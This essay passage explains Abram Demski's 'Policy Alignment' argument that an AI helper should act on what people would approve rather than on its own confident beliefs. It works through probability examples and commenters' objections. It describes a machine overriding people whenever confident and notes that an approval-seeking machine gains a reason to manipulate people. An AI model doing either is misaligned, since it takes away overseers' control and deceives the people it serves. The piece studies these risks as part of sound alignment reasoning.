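In *Policy Alignment*, the AI safety researcher Abram Demski argues for the second rule. This rule avoids having to separate her beliefs from her desires, but his main argument is about trust. Suppose a machine expects a plan to turn out well by human standards, people expect it to turn out badly, and there is no time to find out who is right. A machine that follows the first rule goes ahead. Demski thinks it should hold back, because people have no reason to trust a machine that overrides them whenever it is confident enough. He allows that a machine following the first rule might have set up safeguards beforehand, since people want a say in big decisions.

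The obvious objection is that human beliefs are often wrong. A helper that judged by Romeo's beliefs would bring him the poison. Demski replies that a person's approval of a plan also depends on how reliable she thinks the machine is, so a machine that follows the second rule will mostly act as if she had its information. It can also use any method of prediction that she trusts more than herself.

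This reply works for people who are nearly certain but not for people who are completely certain. Suppose the woman gives A a probability of 0.99 and thinks the machine is right about the drinks 99.9 per cent of the time. If she learned that the machine had located the coffee behind B, her odds of B would be

(0.01 × 0.999) / (0.99 × 0.001) ≈ 10

so she would want it to open B. If she had given A a probability of 0.9999, her odds of B would be only about 1 to 10, and she would want it to open A. If her probability is exactly 1, no record of reliability can change her mind.

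The commenter who raised the case of the winning lottery ticket also argued that, ideally, learning something changes a person's probabilities but not their utilities. The woman would stop wanting the machine to open A as soon as she saw the tea, but she would still want coffee. This is a good reason to treat her certainty as something to correct, although it doesn't show that the machine should act before correcting it.

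Another commenter said that the point of a more intelligent helper is to achieve things its user couldn't foresee. Demski answered that the helper could still search for plans the user would never think of and tell her the results. The commenter doubted this, because a particular answer may look no better to her, given her present beliefs, than any other string of words, so she would have no reason to approve of the helper giving her that answer. Demski said he would try to write a proof that the helper could do this.

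If explaining the plan first can turn disapproval into approval, a machine that seeks approval has a reason to manipulate people. Letting the woman look behind the doors is safer than persuading her, because the evidence doesn't depend on what the machine tells her.

Demski concedes that people's probabilities are probably incoherent, so a machine would have to decide which of their beliefs to take seriously. It would also have to estimate their beliefs and desires well enough to predict their approval. He thinks this approach is less dangerous than the first rule because, for it to fail, the machine would have to be wrong about what people want it to do. Confidence in its own plan wouldn't be enough to make it go ahead.

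The first rule has a similar weakness if the machine can't tell a mistaken belief from a preference. Under the earlier assumptions about how common each is, someone who keeps opening A when the coffee is behind B is more likely to be a tea drinker than a mistaken coffee drinker. Without other evidence, the machine does better by opening A under either rule. The rules lead to different actions only once the machine has good evidence that she is mistaken.

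A third commenter proposed a compromise in which the machine would serve people's utilities using its own beliefs, but ask for clarification when its choice diverged too much from what they would approve of. This works well for the woman at the doors, because the machine can stop and show her the coffee. It doesn't help in Demski's case, where there is no time to ask, or with someone no evidence would convince.

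Someone then has to decide how far to trust the machine in a disagreement. Let t be the probability that it is right, G the gain if it acts and is right, and L the loss if it acts and is wrong. Acting is better on average when

t · G > (1 − t) · L

For the drinks, the gain and the loss are equal, so the machine only has to be right more than half the time. For a plan that could do a hundred times as much harm as good, it has to be right more than 99 per cent of the time. The machine's confidence is a poor estimate of t, because that confidence is what people are disputing. A better estimate would come from past cases in which people were sure the machine was wrong and later found out whether it was.
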